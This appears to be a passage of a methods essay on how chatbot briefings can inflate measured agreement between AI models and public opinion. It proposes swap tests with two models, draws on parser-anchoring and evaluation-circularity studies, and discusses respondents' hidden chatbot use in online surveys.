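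The model's error is 30 points against the unaided answers and 16 against the aided ones. With reflection alone, people would have answered 45 and the error would have been 25. Reflection therefore accounts for 5 points of the apparent 14-point improvement, and the other 9 come from the model moving people toward its own answer.

A researcher who ran this survey would see an unaided average of 40 and an aided average of 54, but could not tell how much of the 14-point rise came from reflection. The rise could come from reflection worth 5 points and a pull of 0.3, reflection worth 14 points and no pull, or reflection that lowered answers by one point and a pull of 0.5. Recruiting more people would not help, because all of these explanations predict the same averages.

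### A test with two briefing models

The swap test can separate the two effects if the second briefing model gives a different answer from the first. Suppose its answer is 20, and the researchers randomly assign each respondent to one model or the other. The second group's average is then 40 + 5 + 0.3 × (20 − 40) = 39. The two aided averages differ by 15 points and the models' answers by 50, so the pull is (54 − 39)/50 = 0.3. Of the first group's 14-point rise, 0.3 × 30 = 9 points are pull and the remaining 5 are reflection. The researchers can then score models against 54 − 9 = 45 instead of 54. They need an unaided group to calculate the 45, but not to estimate the pull.

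The calculation assumes that the pull is proportional to distance, that both models pull equally hard, and that both prompt the same amount of reflection. The second is the most doubtful, because GPT-4o argued one side much better than the other in the feminism experiment. If the first model's pull were 0.4 and the second's 0.1, the averages would be 57 and 43. The test would then estimate the pull at 0.28 and the effect of reflection at 8.6 points instead of 5.

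People also differ in how readily they follow a model. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators with a more favourable view of AI left more of its mistakes uncorrected. Random assignment spreads such people evenly between the two models, so the test still measures the average pull. But the estimate of reflection could be wrong if people who like AI also start with different views on the topic.

A third model would help to check whether the pull is proportional. If its own answer were 50, the formula would predict an average of 48, and an average far from 48 would show that the formula is wrong. The estimated effect of reflection also depends on the order of events. If people reflect first and the model then pulls on the result, averages of 54 and 39 still give a pull of 0.3, but the effect of reflection is about 7 points.

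The test is practical when the models' positions are far apart. If answers vary as much as Americans' answers on euthanasia, about 350 people per model would then be enough to estimate the pull to within 0.1. With models only 10 points apart, the same precision would require about 25 times as many people. Researchers also have to measure each model's position, preferably from its conversations, since the policy experiment suggests that a model's lean on a questionnaire may barely show in a short chat.

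Linguists ran a test of this kind years before chatbots. Projects that label the grammar of sentences often have people correct the output of a *parser*, a program that analyses grammar, because this is faster than starting from scratch. In *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (2016), Berzak, Huang and colleagues suspected that the corrected versions would still resemble the parser's output. Trained students produced three sets of reference analyses for 360 sentences by learners of English. One set started from a person's own analysis, and the other two started from the output of two different parsers, Turbo and RBG. Another student reviewed each analysis without knowing its source. The table shows the percentage of words that each parser analysed correctly according to each reference set.

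| Standard | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| Human analysis, reviewed | 82.3 | 82.1 |
| Turbo's output, reviewed | 89.2 | 84.9 |
| RBG's output, reviewed | 84.4 | 87.9 |

The two parsers scored equally well against the human standard, but each scored higher, by 6.3 points on average, when the standard began with its own output. Each also gained about 2.5 points when the standard began with the other parser's output. About two fifths of the inflation therefore came from habits that the parsers shared, and it could be detected only by comparison with the human standard.

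### When all the models lean the same way

Like any swap test, this one misses a bias that the models share. If both models' own answers are 70, both groups average 54, and all 14 points look like reflection.

Models with different answers can also share a bias in what they tell people. Suppose one model's answer is 70 and the other's is 20, but both leave out the same argument against euthanasia, and the omission raises the average answer by 8 points in each group, to 62 and 47. The difference is still 15, so the test's estimate of the pull, 0.3, is correct, but its estimate of the effect of reflection is 13 points instead of 5.

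Aldahoul and colleagues measured a Democratic lean, and the six models in DeliberationBench had similar effects. Both findings suggest some shared bias. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, Llama's labels matched GPT-4's (F1 of 0.62) better than either model's labels matched the control group's.

In *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?*, Stolwijk, Boukes and Trilling (2025) looked more closely at shared errors. They used 20 combinations of models and instructions to judge whether replies to YouTube videos were rational, and compared the results with human coding. Most combinations matched the human label about 85% of the time. If their errors were independent, all 20 would match it on only about 4% of replies, but they did so on about 20%. Some replies may have been easy, but on the others the models agreed more with each other than with the human coders. Combinations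 with a higher F1 score did not have less bias in the final analysis.

The gap is smaller for moral verdicts. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) collected judgments on 500 short moral cases from human annotators and from models including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2. These three models agreed with each other on 91% of verdicts on average. Each matched the human majority on 88–89%, while the human annotators agreed with each other on 88%.

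Researchers can instruct a model to argue for a missing position, but a model may argue poorly against the side it favors, as GPT-4o did. Briefings written by human advocates of the missing side would be a better comparison. If those briefings changed answers in the same direction as the models did, the change would be less likely to come from a bias peculiar to models.

### When the model's reasons are good

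A respondent can have good reason to move toward a model's answer, for example if the model has corrected her misunderstanding of the law. The formula would still treat that movement as contamination, and subtracting it would remove something she learned.

The parser experiment shows how researchers can test whether such movement is an improvement. Berzak and colleagues asked students who had not worked on a sentence to rank its competing analyses without knowing where each came from. When a reviewer had approved an output that only one parser produced and that differed from the human standard, the judges preferred the human version 74–85% of the time. When both parsers had produced the approved output, that figure was only 52–58%. Following one parser's quirks therefore usually made the analysis worse, while following what the parsers had in common made little difference to its quality.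 A lean that models share could likewise be harmless or even correct. But the judges had detailed grammar guidelines to apply, and there are no such guidelines for moral questions.

A model can reach the same verdict as people for different reasons. Machidon and colleagues also asked annotators and models which of ten moral principles, such as avoiding harm or keeping promises, made an action wrong. For each pair of respondents, they measured overlap as the number of principles both chose divided by the number at least one chose. On everyday moral cases, the average overlap was 0.69 between two of the leading models, 0.42 between two people, and 0.35 between a person and a model. People disagreed about reasons almost as much with each other as with the models. The models were unusual mainly in how similar their reasons were to each other's, so a public briefed by models might end up with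 a narrower set of reasons than it started with.

To show that a model's reasons changed people's answers, researchers could first test those reasons without the model. They would collect the arguments that changed answers, have experts from both sides check them for accuracy, and show them to new respondents without any verdict or mention of AI. If the new respondents' answers changed as much, deference to the model could not explain the change. These respondents would also have to read the best arguments from the opposing briefing, because a one-sided list of true statements can still mislead.

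Another test would have every respondent talk with both models, in random order. If the model at 70 gave better reasons, people should end up closer to 70 than to 20 regardless of which model they talked with first. If they ended up close to the position of whichever model they talked with last, the order of the conversations would have mattered more than the reasons.

Even if these tests succeeded, the score would still be misleading. Research on search engines gives an example. Umbrela uses a language model to judge whether a document answers a query. In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) used it to reorder search systems' results, and human assessors confirmed that the results improved. But when Umbrela also scored the reordered results, its scores exaggerated the improvement. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 with Umbrela but only 0.68 to 0.72 with human assessors.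 The two sets of scores differed on which of two systems was better in 18% of pairs, more than twice as often as before the reordering.

In the same way, a briefing can improve people's answers while making the model's match with them look closer than it was. In the worked example, the model's 9-point gain came from how far it was from the public and how strongly it pulled people's answers toward its own. A model that gave bad reasons but pulled just as strongly would have gained just as much.

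### Safeguards

The obvious precaution is to use one model for the briefing and score another. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026), which describes a system for evaluating written reports, uses models from different families for this reason and warns that circularity can arise accidentally when the same model or a similar prompt is used at two stages. Dietz and colleagues recommend reserving a model family for evaluation, but caution that different families are trained on overlapping data. In the parser experiment, this precaution would have removed about three fifths of the inflation.

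Using one model for the briefing and scoring others can also create new unfairness. Suppose the briefing model's answer is still 70, and the researchers score two other models that answer 60 and 30. After reflection alone, people would average 45, and each model would be off by 15 points. After the briefing, people would average 54, so the first model would be off by 6 points and the second by 24. The first model would score far better only because its answer is closer to the briefing model's.

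*Opposed briefings* use models on either side of the public's position so that their pulls cancel. With models at 70 and 10 and an unaided average of 40, the models' pull moves one group up 9 points and the other down 9, so the combined average rises only by the 5 points from reflection, to 45. With models at 70 and 20, the pulls cancel only partly, and the combined average is 46.5.

The models' pulls cancel out in the average, but they still narrow the spread, because each model pulls extreme answers toward its own position. If unaided answers had a standard deviation of 33 points, as on euthanasia, a pull of 0.3 toward models at 70 and 10 would reduce it to about 25. A score that compares whole distributions would then favour models whose answers cluster near the middle, even though the average was right.

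Every design also needs unaided answers, either from a separate group or from the same people before the briefing. Asking the same people first follows a principle that *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Dietz, 2026) applies to expert reviewers, who tend to approve a model's proposal if they see it before forming their own opinion. In a survey, however, someone who has just committed to an answer may defend it. Randomly assigning some people to answer only once, after the briefing, would show how much this matters.

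Dietz also has people decide what information is important before the model starts. The model may then reword their notes and search for matches, but may not add criteria of its own. A survey could similarly have supporters and opponents of euthanasia agree on a list of facts and arguments, and the model would explain items from the list and answer questions about them. This would limit the model's choice of topics, although its wording and emphasis could still favour one side.

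A dialogue in which the model only asks questions avoids giving respondents the answer that researchers will later score. But questions can also steer people, so this kind of dialogue still needs the two-model test, with two questioning models whose own answers differ.

Outsiders could check published transcripts for verdicts, false claims and missing arguments, but couldn't learn from them what the same respondents would have said after a different conversation. Transcripts about euthanasia may also reveal illnesses, bereavements or religious beliefs, so researchers would have to remove private details or restrict access. Like published poll results, the transcripts and answers could end up in later models' training data, a danger Dietz and colleagues describe for published test collections. Researchers could keep some of the questions and answers private, and publish the briefing model's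 instructions and exact version so that others can repeat the conversations.

The easiest safeguard is to report scores against both unaided and aided answers. In the example, readers would see from the errors of 30 and 16 that the briefing accounts for nearly half of the apparent distance. Adding the score after the two-model correction, 25, would show how much of the improvement could come from reflection. If models rank differently against the two sets of answers, a developer could pick the more flattering ranking. Researchers could prevent this by naming their main score before they collect the data.

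### Respondents who already use chatbots

All of these comparisons assume that unaided respondents answer without a model, but in an online survey they could have a chatbot open in another tab. *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate* (Zulkey, 2024) describes a study of about 800 Prolific users in which about a third said they had used a language model for open-ended survey questions. Fewer than one in ten did so very often, and the most common reason was needing help to express their thoughts. Participants were reporting their past behaviour, so these figures do not measure the share of answers in any one survey that came from a chatbot.

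Behaviour during a survey suggests that the problem depends heavily on where researchers recruit. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025 and recorded when people copied questions and pasted in text. In the basic version, they flagged four of 50 participants (8%) on Prolific and 83.7% of those on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Across all three versions on Prolific, they flagged five of 150 participants, none of whom admitted using AI. Many of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, which may indicate coordinated fraud.

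Recruitment companies have found much less. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes a study in which fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies contained text that a human probably didn't write. The share on Mechanical Turk was about 16%. Prolific funded the study and supplied the detection tool. The political scientist Sean Westwood objects that outsiders can't check the results because Prolific has not released the tool. The participants also had good records on their platforms, so the figures may not apply to less carefully chosen samples.

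For the euthanasia item, the important question is whether people use chatbots to choose an answer on a scale. Xu and Malkin found that suspected chatbot users answered six of nine multiple-choice opinion questions differently from other participants. But the suspected users did worse on a comprehension question that the leading chatbots answered correctly, so they may have used a chatbot for the written answers and clicked through the rest carelessly. In that case, their ratings would add noise rather than a model's opinion.

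Researchers can reduce participants' use of language models, but cannot rule it out. When Xu and Malkin asked one group on Prolific not to use AI, they detected no use, although the group had only 50 people. Odd questions helped to identify suspected users. When asked for the shape of a red ball, most suspected users wrote "sphere" or "spherical", while most others wrote "round" or "circle". Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk was less successful. At least 27.5% of participants may still have used a model, and 29.4% gave useless or irrelevant answers.

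AI-assisted responses may get harder to detect as software agents become able to fill in whole surveys. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, had an agent imitate individual respondents from three real surveys. Existing detectors mostly scored between 0.50 and 0.65 at telling the agent from the people, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Wang and colleagues raised the average to 0.75 by looking at patterns across all of a respondent's answers, such as how much the answers varied in length. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of real people, their method caught only 28% of the agent's responses. It also needs several written answers, so it doesn't work on surveys that consist of ratings. The study tested what an agent could do and did not measure how often people use one this way.

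Hidden chatbot use would distort the estimate of reflection in particular. Suppose a quarter of the supposedly unaided respondents in the worked example consulted a model whose own answer was 70 and then answered 54, like the briefed group. The unaided average would be 43.5 instead of 40. The pull estimated from the two briefed groups would still be 0.3, but the estimated effect of reflection would fall from 5 points to about 2.6. The model's measured error against the unaided answers would also fall, from 30 points to 26.5.

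Respondents who answer on their own may still have discussed the topic with a chatbot the month before. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, about half used chatbots and about a quarter did so daily (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). Only 13% used them for news, but six in ten read the AI summaries that search engines show above their results. In a March survey, Ipsos (2026) found that 31% of American adults had used ChatGPT in the past week.

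These figures measure exposure and do not show that it changed anyone's views. Most chatbot use has nothing to do with euthanasia, and much of the effect of political conversations fades within months. Chatbot users' answers still count as unaided. But if regular use has already moved the public toward the models' positions, both the unaided and briefed groups will include that shift, so comparing them cannot reveal it.

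Older surveys can help. The American answers on euthanasia in the World Values Survey date from 2017, five years before ChatGPT's release. Wang and colleagues chose surveys from before 2020 to be sure that people had written every answer. But opinions may have changed since then for reasons unrelated to AI. In new surveys, researchers could ask respondents whether they have discussed the topic with a chatbot, and could interview some of them in person, where it is hard to consult one unnoticed. A difference between users and non-users would not prove influence, since younger Americans use chatbots more and may hold different views anyway. Following the same people over several years would give better evidence, especially if researchers recorded their views before they started using chatbots.
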